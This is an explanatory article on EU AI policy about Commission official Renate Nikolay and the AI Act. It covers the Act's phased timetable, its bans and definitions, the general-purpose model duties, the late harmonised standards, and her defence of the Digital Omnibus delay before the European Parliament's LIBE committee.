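# Renate Nikolay on the EU AI Act's timetable, guidelines and simplification

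## Nikolay's role and the first two stages of the AI Act

Renate Nikolay is a German lawyer and a senior official of the European Commission, the executive of the European Union. Since 1 December 2022 she has been a Deputy Director-General of the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), the Commission department that oversees the AI Act. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start on four dates over the following three years. The first two sets of duties took effect on schedule in 2025. The other two cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and they set off a long argument in Brussels because the guidelines and technical standards that companies wanted to work from were late. Nikolay is one of the officials who have argued the Commission's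 side to the European Parliament.

### Her post and what her words count for

DG CONNECT resembles a national ministry. It makes digital policy, funds research and enforces EU rules on online platforms, digital markets and AI, as the European Commission explains in *Communications Networks, Content and Technology*. It divides its work among lettered directorates. Directorate A, the AI Office, supervises general-purpose AI models and coordinates the application of the Act. Its director is Lucilla Sioli.

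Nikolay oversees directorates that deal with connectivity, platforms, data and media, according to *Deputy Director-General in charge of Directorates B, D, F, G & I*, from the Publications Office of the EU. She does not run the AI Office. Her speaker biography for a 2026 trade fair, MWC Barcelona's *Renate Nikolay*, lists the same areas and adds "international and interinstitutional relations", but does not mention AI. Interinstitutional relations are the Commission's dealings with Parliament and with the Council, where national governments sit. That part of her job probably explains why she answers questions about a law that another part of the department administers. Sioli answers them too, and on 4 February 2026 presented the European Parliament's AI working group with the Commission's plan to amend the Act.

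Before joining DG CONNECT, Nikolay worked on trade and then justice. She worked for Germany's economics ministry and at its mission to the EU, then joined the Commission's trade department in 2003 and took part in world trade talks and in negotiating the EU's free trade agreement with South Korea. From 2011 to 2014 she led a unit in the justice department that handled legislation and international negotiations. She then ran the private office of Věra Jourová, first as commissioner for justice and later as vice-president for values and transparency, until she moved to her present post (European Commission, *Renate Nikolay*). When the Commission appointed her, it cited her experience of negotiating at European and international level (notice reposted by IEU Monitoring, 2022).

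Nikolay's years in justice are the most relevant here because they overlapped with the making of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Commission proposed it in 2012, lawmakers adopted it in 2016, and it applied from May 2018. *Renate Nikolay*, by the Brussels think tank CERRE, credits her with a "key role" in the reform's adoption, and Andrews's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism* calls her a veteran of the GDPR negotiations. She had therefore already seen a large digital law go from text to practice, and she has drawn on that experience when defending changes to the AI Act. Her part in the AI Act began after she joined DG CONNECT, more than a year and a half after the Commission had proposed the Act and about a year before Parliament and Council reached a deal on it.

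Nikolay is a deputy director-general, one of the officials who prepare the Commission's proposals and then explain and defend them once they are adopted. The college of 27 commissioners takes the Commission's political decisions, and only the college can adopt a proposal for a law. Henna Virkkunen is the commissioner who answers politically for the AI Act. When Nikolay described "what we try to do with this omnibus" to Parliament's civil liberties committee (LIBE) on 26 January 2026, she was speaking for the Commission. Her account is good evidence of the reasons the Commission gives for a proposal, but not of what Virkkunen has decided or will concede, and Nikolay could not have bound the college to a compromise. Her traceable statements mostly concern the later stages of the Act, and the Commission's account of the first two comes from its published notices and guidelines.

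### The timetable as lawmakers first wrote it

Article 113 of the Act set the dates when its parts would start to apply, and a few transitional provisions set the remaining dates.

| Date | What applied from then, under the 2024 text |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Legal definitions, a duty on companies to ensure that staff understand the AI they use ("AI literacy"), and bans on eight practices |
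| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose AI models; rules on governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk AI systems in listed uses such as hiring (Annex III); transparency duties; the AI Office's powers to enforce the general-purpose rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I); end of the grace period for older general-purpose models |

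The high-risk duties make up most of the law. A provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and arrange for human oversight. These duties take longer to prepare for than a ban, which is why their dates were set late. The high-risk dates in the table no longer apply because lawmakers amended the Act in 2026. The European Parliament approved the change in June, as announced in *AI Act* (2026).

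### February 2025: the bans

The bans cover practices that lawmakers thought no safeguard could make acceptable. Eight of them took effect in February 2025, and the European Commission lists them in *AI Act*. One forbids harmful manipulation or deception, and another forbids the harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities, such as those that come with age or disability. A third forbids social scoring, which means rating people by their conduct or character and then treating them badly in ways the conduct does not justify. The Act also forbids predicting from a personal profile alone that someone will commit a crime.

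The remaining four deal with faces, bodies and emotions. Nobody may scrape the internet or CCTV footage without a specific target to build a facial recognition database. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions. Sorting people by biometric data to deduce protected traits such as religion or sexual orientation is illegal, and so, in general, is the police use of live biometric identification in public places. Some of these bans have exceptions. Police may use live identification to search for an abducted person or to stop a terrorist attack, for instance, if a court or an independent authority agrees, and an employer may use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. (A ninth ban, on AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.)

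The AI Act's bans applied from February 2025, but companies could not be fined under the Act for breaking them until August. The penalty rules were part of the second stage, as Digital Watch noted in *EU confirms AI Act rollout and releases GPAI Code of Practice*. They set a maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. Member states also had until August to name the authorities that would enforce the bans. The bans were still law in those six months, and anyone harmed by a banned system could go to a national court.

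### What counts as an AI system

The Act's definition of an AI system has seven elements. The bans and the high-risk duties apply only to software that meets this definition, so it had to take effect on the same day as the bans.

An AI system is machine-based, so it runs on hardware and software. It operates with some degree of autonomy, so it can produce a result without a person controlling every step; a tool that someone works entirely by hand does not qualify. It may adapt after deployment, for example by continuing to learn from its users, but a system that never changes after release can still qualify. Its objectives can be explicit, because a developer wrote them in, or implicit in the data and in how the system behaves. It infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. These outputs can influence a physical or virtual environment,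 such as a warehouse floor or a web page.

The fifth element, inference, is nearly always what distinguishes an AI system from other software. A payroll program also runs on a machine, serves a purpose and changes something in the world, but it can't work out for itself how to get from input to output, either by learning from data or by reasoning over encoded knowledge. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined solely by people.

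The Commission's guidelines on the definition give a spam filter as an example of a system it covers. Developers train the filter on e-mails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and it applies the patterns it learns to new mail. The guidelines exclude a traditional chess program if it searches through possible moves by a fixed method and scores each position with rules of thumb that its programmers chose. Even if it can beat every human player, the program is excluded because it did not learn how to play from data.

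This distinction is not perfectly clear. The preamble accepts logic-based and knowledge-based methods as AI, so an engineer could fairly ask why a chess program that uses logic to choose its moves is excluded. The answer has financial consequences. By the reasoning that excludes the chess program, a tool that ranks job applicants by a fixed checklist could fall outside the Act altogether, while a tool that learned its ranking from past hires would be covered and classed as high-risk.

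### Guidelines that came after the rules

On 13 November 2024 the European Commission asked companies, authorities and others for their views on two sets of guidelines, one on the AI Act's bans and one on its definition of an AI system (*Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition*, 2024). Its stated aim was to help people comply ahead of 2 February 2025, which left under twelve weeks to consult on, draft and approve the guidelines.

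The bans and the definition of an AI system took effect on Sunday 2 February, before the European Commission had published its guidelines on either. A day later, Agence Europe remarked in *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) that the guidelines on the bans should have coincided with the rules. The Commission published those guidelines on 4 February (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025) and the guidelines on the definition on 6 February (*The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*, 2025).

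The delays of two and four days were short, but a firm that was unsure about a product needed to read the guidelines on the bans before the bans began. Those guidelines run to well over 100 pages, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes in *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The version the Commission approved in February was also still formally a draft. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that versions in all the EU's official languages have been available only since 29 July 2025, almost six months after the bans began.

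Neither set of guidelines is legally binding. The European Commission says that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively, and it expects to update the guidelines on the definition as new cases come up. The guidelines show companies how the Commission reads the law, but a court could read it differently.

### August 2025: general-purpose models

The second stage applied to the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. Article 53 requires the model's provider to keep technical documentation for the authorities and give those developers the information they need. The provider must also have a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

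Article 55 adds duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

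These duties are broad, and the Act provided for a code of practice to specify them. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission presented it in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every GPAI provider, while the longest chapter, on safety and security, applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. The transparency chapter includes a form on which a provider records how it trained the model, what kinds of data it used and how much energy the training took. The safety chapter requires both a written framework that sets acceptable levels of risk before release and, in most circumstances, an evaluation by outsiders.

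The code was due on 2 May. Claims Journal (2025) reported on 3 July that its absence was one reason Google, Meta, the French AI company Mistral and several governments were asking for a delay to the Act. The code came out ten weeks late, 23 days before the duties it explains took effect on 2 August. The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, found it adequate on 1 August, as Digital Policy Alert recorded in *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. Separate Commission guidelines, which help a company work out whether it is a GPAI provider at all, also came out only in July. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) described them as an interpretative framework to go with the code.

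The duties applied to new models from August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A company that released a model in September 2025 without the required documentation was breaking the law, but for the next eleven months the AI Office had no power to fine it or order the model off the market. The law firm DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also relayed the Commission's assurance that, during that first year, the AI Office would not reproach a company that had signed the code but was still implementing parts of it. The Office's powers have since begun on schedule, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

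The European Commission says the rules become enforceable in 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025. Article 111 of the Act also gives providers of these older models until 2 August 2027 to comply, so both the duty and its enforcement are delayed. Only new models went through a period in which the law applied but the regulator could not enforce it.

This arrangement may explain why the late code did less damage than it might have, since providers had a year to adjust before enforcement began. Under the original text, there was no such gap for high-risk systems, because their duties and the power to punish breaches were both due to take effect in August 2026.

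### How a standard differs from a guideline or a code

High-risk providers were waiting mainly for harmonised standards, which have a legal force that the guidelines and the code lack. The Act requires, for instance, that a high-risk system reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it gives no figure. A standard can turn that requirement into procedures and tests that an engineer can carry out.

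The Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to the European standards bodies, in this case CEN and CENELEC. It issued decisions requesting standards for the high-risk requirements in 2023 and 2025, according to a Commission presentation in the files of the Council of the EU. Technical committees, in which industry is well represented, then write the text. If the Commission finds that the result meets the request, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A provider may comply in another way, but it must then prove that its approach is good enough. For some biometric systems, a provider may assess its own system only if it has applied the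 standards in full. Otherwise, it must use an outside assessor.

This gives a technical committee a good deal of public authority, which has drawn scrutiny. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudswoman, asked the Commission to be more open about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

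If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications itself. These carry the same presumption of conformity as a standard. They are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so has to justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

A code of practice gives less protection. Signing the GPAI code helps a company demonstrate compliance and reduces its paperwork, but, as DLA Piper stressed, it brings no legal presumption. Under the Act, the code is a stopgap until a harmonised standard for GPAI models exists. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, reported that the Commission wanted to test the code first, which could leave companies without legal certainty until at least 2030.

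Guidelines give no presumption of conformity either. Companies use them mostly to find out whether, for example, their recruitment software is high-risk and what a duty means, whereas they use standards to learn how to build and test the software so that it passes. Companies need both for high-risk systems, but the newsletter adamleonsmith reported that the standards, due in August 2025, had slipped into 2026. The first high-risk duties were set for August 2026.

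## Missing standards and Nikolay's case for later deadlines

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had until 31 August 2025 to deliver the standards for high-risk AI. Companies would then have had eleven months to test their products against the standards before the first high-risk duties began. CEN and CENELEC missed the date and by October were aiming for the end of 2026. Their delay became the Commission's main reason for moving the deadlines, and Nikolay starts from it when she defends the move.

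### Why the standards were late

CEN-CENELEC warned of the delay in April 2025, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. It gave mostly procedural reasons. Each draft still had to go through editing, Commission assessment, consultations and votes, and the standards bodies wanted agreement from stakeholders across Europe.

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, a year before lawmakers adopted the final text of the Act. It updated the request to match that text only in June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025). By then the deadline was less than three months away. The drafters had worked for two years from a request that predated the law, but they could follow the negotiations in the meantime, so the late update probably does not explain the whole delay. In May 2025 the Commission told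 the drafting committee, JTC 21, to take responsibility for its work, though it also acknowledged progress, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s AI standard setters told to step up, while progress is acknowledged*.

In October the standards bodies changed their procedure. Normally a working group drafts a standard by consensus, national members and others comment on it in a public "enquiry", and a formal vote follows. Under the new measures, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then show them to the working groups for final comments. If the enquiry went well, the bodies would skip the formal vote and hold comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard. Bertuzzi (2025) reported strong opposition from the specialists involved,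 and critics thought the decision broke the bodies' internal rules.

Even with these shortcuts, the target for the standards was the fourth quarter of 2026. On the original timetable, the first duties they were meant to explain would have applied two to five months earlier. The presumption of conformity would have begun only after the Commission had checked the standards and published references to them.

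### How the Commission's position changed

At first the Commission talked about helping companies meet the existing date. In April 2025 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it might consider "temporary alternative solutions" to guide providers if the standards were late, Euronews (2025) reported.

By 4 June, DLA Piper was telling clients that a pause was under consideration (*The European Commission considers pause on AI Act’s entry into application*, 2025). Ministers raised the idea on 6 June, and Commissioner Virkkunen did not rule it out. As talk of a delay spread, she also said, in remarks quoted by adamleonsmith, that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the Act started to apply.

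Business pressure grew at the start of July, when a group of business leaders published an open letter welcoming talk of postponing enforcement while guidelines and standards were unfinished. The law firm Pinsent Masons relayed a Politico report that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules. Virkkunen had told Politico that the decision would depend partly on whether the standards were finished.

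On 4 July Regnier said the Commission would not stop the clock, pause the Act or grant a grace period. Five days later Kroet (2025) reported in *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act* that more than 50 organisations, including the digital rights group Access Now, opposed any delay because it would undermine accountability.

The standards were still not ready at the end of August. On 22 September Yvo Volman, the director for data in DG CONNECT, told Parliament's LIBE committee that there would be no "overall moratorium on the AI Act". Asked whether this also ruled out a partial pause, he said only that the Commission was focused on making the rules work in practice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported the exchange in *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. Politico was reporting at the time that the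 Commission was considering a pause of six or twelve months for high-risk AI. On 23 September Denmark, which then chaired the Council's meetings, sent national governments a note asking whether the late standards could justify a "pause". Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act* reported that they were divided.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which would delay the high-risk duties by up to sixteen months for listed uses such as hiring (Annex III) and by up to twelve for regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I).

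Andrews, in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*, calls this a reversal in tone from the summer, when Commission representatives had promised to hold firm. It also reversed the substance of what Regnier said on 4 July. Virkkunen's position had changed much less, since she had for months treated the standards as a condition. Volman had denied only a general moratorium, and the proposal left the bans and the main duties for general-purpose models in force.

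### How the proposed trigger worked

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would make the new start dates depend on whether "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These could be harmonised standards, common specifications that the Commission can write itself, or Commission guidelines. Once the Commission adopted a formal decision confirming that the measures were adequate, the duties for Annex III systems would start six months later and those for Annex I systems twelve months later.

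The proposal also set final start dates in case the decision came late or never came. Annex III duties would start no later than 2 December 2027, and Annex I duties no later than 2 August 2028.

Suppose the Commission had adopted its decision on 1 March 2027. A company selling recruitment software would have had to comply six months later, on 1 September, because that falls before the long-stop date of 2 December 2027. If the Commission had instead adopted the decision on 1 October 2027, six months later would have been 1 April 2028. The long-stop date would have come first, so the company would have had to comply from 2 December 2027 regardless of the decision.

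The last useful day for a decision on Annex III was therefore about 2 June 2027, according to *AI Omnibus* (2025), a presentation the European Commission gave to national governments in December. The same calculation gives 2 August 2027 for Annex I.

The proposal did not define "adequate". The Commission left the conditions open on purpose so that it could act even if some standards were further along than others, according to slides in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025). It could also have relied on guidelines alone. A decision would therefore not have guaranteed companies a finished standard to work from. Nor would the long-stop date, which applied whether or not any support existed.

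The delay also covered the rules that classify systems, so no system would legally have counted as high-risk until the start date. This affected parts of the Act that the proposal did not postpone, such as Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI. The European Commission acknowledged that this article could apply on time and still have no practical effect.

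### Why the Commission preferred a trigger to a fixed date

The Commission proposed a trigger mainly because lawmakers had guessed wrong in 2024 about how long the preparations would take, and a new fixed date would have been another guess. The trigger would let the duties start soon after the support was ready, while the long-stop dates would prevent an endless delay and give companies a date to plan around.

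The Commission also had to explain why it should take the decision itself. It said this was the fastest legal route and that it would only confirm that enough support existed, not choose the start date. That is formally correct, since the law would fix the six- and twelve-month periods. In practice, though, an official who decides when undefined conditions are met has considerable influence over the date.

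Under the trigger, the Annex III duties could have started around the end of June 2027, five months before the long-stop date, if the standards had arrived at the end of 2026 and the Commission had then made an immediate decision. Any time the Commission needed to check the standards would have reduced that gain. Companies would also not have known in advance which month in 2027 to prepare for. Relying on guidelines instead of waiting for the standards could have brought the duties into force earlier, but with weaker support for companies.

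Denmark put this choice to the other governments in a discussion paper, the Council of the European Union's *AI Omnibus* (2025), for a meeting on 15 December. Denmark asked whether they backed the trigger, wanted a stronger say over whether the support was adequate, or preferred fixed dates.

The proposal was only a draft law, and there was little time to adopt it. Unless Parliament and the Council did so before 2 August 2026, the original date would apply, whether or not standards were ready. According to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU AI Act delays could be separated out*, the Commission was already considering a separate proposal containing only the delay, in case the wider package stalled.

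### Nikolay's argument

Nikolay began defending the package in Parliament on 3 December 2025, two weeks after its publication. She discussed it with the internal market committee (IMCO) while Virkkunen took it to the industry committee, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs prepare ground for delicate debate on digital simplification ‘omnibus’*. Her reasoning appears in her statements at the LIBE hearing of 26 January 2026.

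"These standards are not ready," Nikolay told the committee, in remarks quoted by Andrews. The Commission had therefore given itself "a bit more time to work on either guidelines or specification or standards", so as to give companies legal certainty and have "the full system in place". She also drew on her experience of the GDPR, which, in Andrews's paraphrase, had shown the dangers of a fragmented approach and the need for legal certainty. The missing standards suggested, again in his paraphrase, that the AI Act would run into similar trouble. Nikolay said lawmakers could ignore this and "simply run into this without legal certainty", or deal with it beforehand. She wanted everyone, nationally and at European level, to be "ready to fully apply" when the full application date came.

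Her case is strongest when these remarks are read with the Commission's written reasoning. Without standards that turn the Act's general requirements into tests, each provider has to guess how much is enough, and each national authority has to judge that guess without a common measure. Two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same hiring tool. Companies would pay for advice that might turn out to be wrong, and some might keep a lawful product off the market. If a limited delay gives standards bodies time to finish the tests and authorities time to prepare, the same duties can work properly from the day they apply.

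This argument does not assume that the duties are too heavy. Someone who wants strict rules for high-risk AI could accept it, provided the extra time led to better compliance.

### Facts and judgements in her case

Nikolay was right that the standards were not ready. They were almost five months overdue when she spoke, and the bodies writing them did not expect to finish before the last quarter of the year. She was also right that a "full system" was lacking, since many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would supervise the Act.

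The claim that companies lacked legal certainty without standards is partly true, because they could not obtain the presumption of conformity. But the Commission itself reminded governments in December that providers could comply without standards. Applying the duties in August 2026 would have been harder and riskier for companies, but not impossible. There is little evidence of how much harder it would have been.

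The Commission's staff estimated that missing standards would raise the cost of the high-risk rules by 34%, or €68–204 million a year. The percentage came from a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. The survey drew 44 responses, and companies could choose which sections to answer. On this question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, about 13% expected 50–80%, and about 27% expected 20–50%. The remaining 40% gave no figure. These answers average 34% if the top group is counted as 80%, the two middle groups at their midpoints, and those who gave no figure as zero. The published shares are also consistent with only 15 or 30 companies having answered the question. The staff then applied the 34% to a cost range from the Commission's original assessment of the Act, in which the upper estimate for compliance was five times the lower one. The result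 supports the view that standards save money, but it is weak evidence of how much.

The same consultations suggest that standards were only part of the problem. In a separate panel of small and medium-sized companies, 30% named uncertainty about the Act's scope and applicable rules as a difficulty, while 18% named access to standards, guidance or other tools. In the cost survey, 75% of companies complained of ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance, and 52.5% complained of delays in standardisation. The Commission is responsible for explaining the law's scope, but on 2 February 2026, a week after Nikolay's appearance, it missed its legal deadline for guidance on which systems are high-risk. Her point about legal certainty still holds, but the Commission shares responsibility with the standards bodies for the lack of it.

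The comparison with the GDPR depends on a judgement about how similar the two laws are. They share a weakness, since both rely heavily on national authorities that can interpret the same words differently. In the cost survey, 57% of companies expected fragmented oversight to be a problem under the AI Act. Common standards should help, but authorities could still differ in their staffing, their priorities and their treatment of companies that choose another way to comply. The GDPR's history is therefore a good reason to want common tests before enforcement begins, but a weaker reason to expect a delay to prevent fragmentation.

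The proposed timetable gave some support to her prediction that everyone would be ready when the date came. If the standards arrived in the last quarter of 2026, companies would have between eleven and fourteen months before the Annex III long-stop date, at least as long as the original plan had allowed them. But the standards bodies had already missed one deadline, and the long-stop date would apply even if they missed the next one. Companies would then face the problem Nikolay described, but in December 2027 instead of August 2026, with Commission guidelines as the fallback.

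Whether the delay was justified is a question of values. The Commission's staff accepted that it could postpone the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but considered this proportionate because unworkable or extremely expensive rules would restrict the freedom to run a business. For some systems, the benefits might never have come, because most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. A private employer's hiring tool first sold in January 2027, for example, would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the start under the original dates, but under the proposal it could have stayed exempt unless its design changed significantly.

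## Objections to the delay and Nikolay's replies

Nikolay heard most of the objections at a single meeting. According to the European Parliament's *Other events*, she and Ana Gallego Torres, the Commission's director-general for justice, presented two digital simplification packages, one on AI and one on data, to the LIBE committee on 26 January 2026. Ermert reported in *Digital "Omnibus"* (2026), for the German technology site heise, that members of almost every political group were critical. Much of the criticism concerned the data package, which would narrow the definition of personal data. On AI, members asked whose idea the changes were, why they came so early and which safeguards would be removed.

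### Whether the changes came from Big Tech

Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, was one of the two members steering the AI proposal through Parliament. He was astonished that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article", according to Ermert's translated report. Andrews quotes him asking what precedent this set. He suggested that the EU's ability to regulate at all was in doubt if a law stood only until powerful lobby groups or a foreign government objected to it.

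McNamara's phrase matches the title of an analysis from the same month, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The two campaign groups set the Commission's text beside lobbying papers from technology companies and their trade associations. For the AI Act, the comparison comes out like this:

| Change | What industry asked for | What the Commission proposed |
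|---|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk duties | DigitalEurope: at least 12 months after the standards. CCIA: at least 12 months after guidance, codes or standards. Meta: pause the Act first, then reform it | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with final dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| Registering systems that a provider considers exempt | Dot Europe: no registration if the provider gives concrete reasons. DigitalEurope: abolish registration and the databases | No registration for these systems; the database stays for high-risk ones |
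| Using sensitive data to correct bias | Google: extend the permission to all AI systems and general-purpose models | Permission for providers and deployers of all AI systems and models |

Nikolay answered that "the simplification agenda has nothing to do with US lobbying". She said the Commission had developed it long before the current US administration and called it "very much a result of Letta and Draghi". Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, both former Italian prime ministers, wrote reports in 2024 on the EU's single market and its competitiveness, respectively. She added that European businesses had felt nobody was listening to their concerns about compliance costs. Markeviciute's article, *€500 billion-worth European data economy troubles continue*, transcribes this answer from the committee's recording. The article argues for simplification, but Andrews's news report agrees with it on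 the main points, Nikolay's references to European businesses and Draghi.

Nikolay was right about the age of the agenda, since both reports came out before the US election of November 2024. European companies had also asked for a delay themselves. Kroet reported that in July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, called for a "two-year clock-stop".

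But McNamara was asking about particular articles, which a general agenda from 2024 doesn't explain. The Commission was still ruling out a pause in July 2025, well after both reports. The late standards explain the new dates well, but not why the Commission dropped a registration duty or widened the permission to use sensitive data, since neither depends on a technical standard. Those two changes are also the closest to what the lobbyists wrote.

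The Commission gave industry less than it wanted on the dates and did not grant the general pause Meta wanted. The campaign groups looked for matches between what companies requested and what the Commission proposed, but did not count the requests it refused. They also did not separate American companies' requests from European ones. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing by Niestadt for Parliament's research service, reports that Connect Europe, which represents European telecoms operators, also wanted the registration duty removed. The overlap shows that large technology companies got several things they had asked for, but not that they got them because they asked. Nikolay also did not offer enough evidence to support her claim of "nothing to do with".

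Another weakness of her appeal to European business is that companies did not all ask for a delay. When the Commission invited evidence on the package in autumn 2025, several business representatives wanted later dates for the high-risk rules. Niestadt reports that small and medium-sized companies mostly asked for support tools, guidance and simpler compliance instead of changes to the law.

### Why revise a law before it fully applies

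Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a Spanish Social Democrat, pointed out that the AI Act had taken years to negotiate and did not yet apply in full. Lawmakers normally revise a law after seeing how it works. The high-risk duties did not yet bind any company, so nobody could point to a failure in practice. He wanted to see a record of the Commission's reasoning for reopening the law, to rebut the suspicion that it was bowing to outside pressure.

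Nikolay replied with her legal-certainty argument that it was better to act before problems arose. This reply is sound as far as the dates are concerned. If the Commission had waited until August 2026 to see whether companies could manage without standards, the companies would already have spent the money.

Missing standards are a weaker justification for the rest of the package. They had nothing to do with the Commission's proposal to replace companies' existing AI literacy duty with a duty on itself and the member states to promote such literacy. Training duties for those who use high-risk systems would remain. Niestadt puts the saving from replacing the literacy duty at €222.75 million a year, more than half of the €429.5 million that the Commission hoped the AI amendments might save.

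Nikolay also didn't produce the record that López Aguilar asked for. She told the committee that months of consultation had preceded the proposal, and the European Commission did list the consultations. Three in spring 2025, on AI strategy, cybersecurity and data, drew 718 responses in total. A call for evidence on the simplification package drew 513 more, and 106 small and medium-sized companies answered a separate panel. The call closed on 14 October, five weeks before the Commission adopted the proposal. Niestadt calls the consultations "quite brief". They show what companies and campaigners wanted, but not how officials got from those answers to these amendments.

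EU Perspectives, a news site, reported that McNamara complained at the hearing about the lack of an impact assessment. In an impact assessment, the Commission compares several policy options and estimates their effects before it proposes a law. Before Parliament appointed him to the file, McNamara had written that "urgency cannot replace evidence, transparency, or accountability", as quoted in IAPP's *Irish MEP McNamara tapped AI Omnibus rapporteur*.

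The Commission justified skipping an impact assessment by saying that the amendments were technical and that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". The second reason is hard to accept. Weeks later Denmark was asking governments to choose between three options for the dates alone. The Commission could also have compared delaying every high-risk duty with delaying only those that need a standard. Its own rules require an impact assessment when it has a choice between alternative options.

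The staff working document accompanying the proposal estimated savings for companies and discussed fundamental rights, but it did not quantify what people might lose while the duties were on hold. That matters because the case for proceeding depends on weighing the savings against those losses.

The Commission also skipped impact assessments for proposals on corporate sustainability, migrant smuggling and farm policy, citing urgency. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found maladministration in how it had prepared them (European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026)). Her finding did not cover the AI proposal, for which the Commission gave a different reason.

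### Suspension or simplification

Committee members spoke of a "deregulation initiative". According to EU Perspectives, Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat, called the new timetable a de facto suspension of the high-risk rules, and Nikolay replied that simplification was not deregulation. Ermert reports that Nikolay described simpler European rules and more competitive European companies as the package's central goals.

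Whether she was right depends on the part of the package. The new dates did not change the high-risk duties themselves, and the long-stop dates meant that any suspension would end. But most systems sold before the duties applied could remain exempt permanently unless their design changed. The Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky called this "a loophole" in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected a large share of the high-risk systems marketed before December 2027 never to have to comply. The original Act contained the same exemption, but the delay gave companies up to sixteen more months to use it.

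The organisations that opposed a delay in July 2025 had anticipated this dispute when they wrote to Commissioner Virkkunen that simplification should not drive deregulation, "especially in the absence of credible evidence" that it was necessary or effective. By January, the missing standards gave the Commission better evidence that simplification was necessary, but not yet that it was effective.

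### Self-assessment and the public register

Sippel also objected that AI companies could decide for themselves whether their systems were high-risk. The 2024 Act already allowed this under Article 6(3), which lets a provider conclude that a system used in an Annex III area such as hiring is exempt because it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but a tool that profiles applicants could not, because the Act always treats profiling in these areas as high-risk.

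As a check on this freedom, Article 49(2) required a provider that exempted its own system to register it in an EU database before selling it. The entry had to state the system's purpose, the ground for exemption and, briefly, why that ground applied. Most of the database would be public, so a journalist, a trade union or a competitor could see that a company had exempted its hiring tool and could challenge the exemption.

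The Commission proposed to delete this duty. Providers would still have to write down their assessment before putting the system on the market, as Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, and authorities, but not the public, could ask to see it. The law firm welcomed the change as relief from a disproportionate burden, arguing that these systems by definition pose no significant risk. That argument assumes that the provider has classified its system correctly, which the register would let others check.

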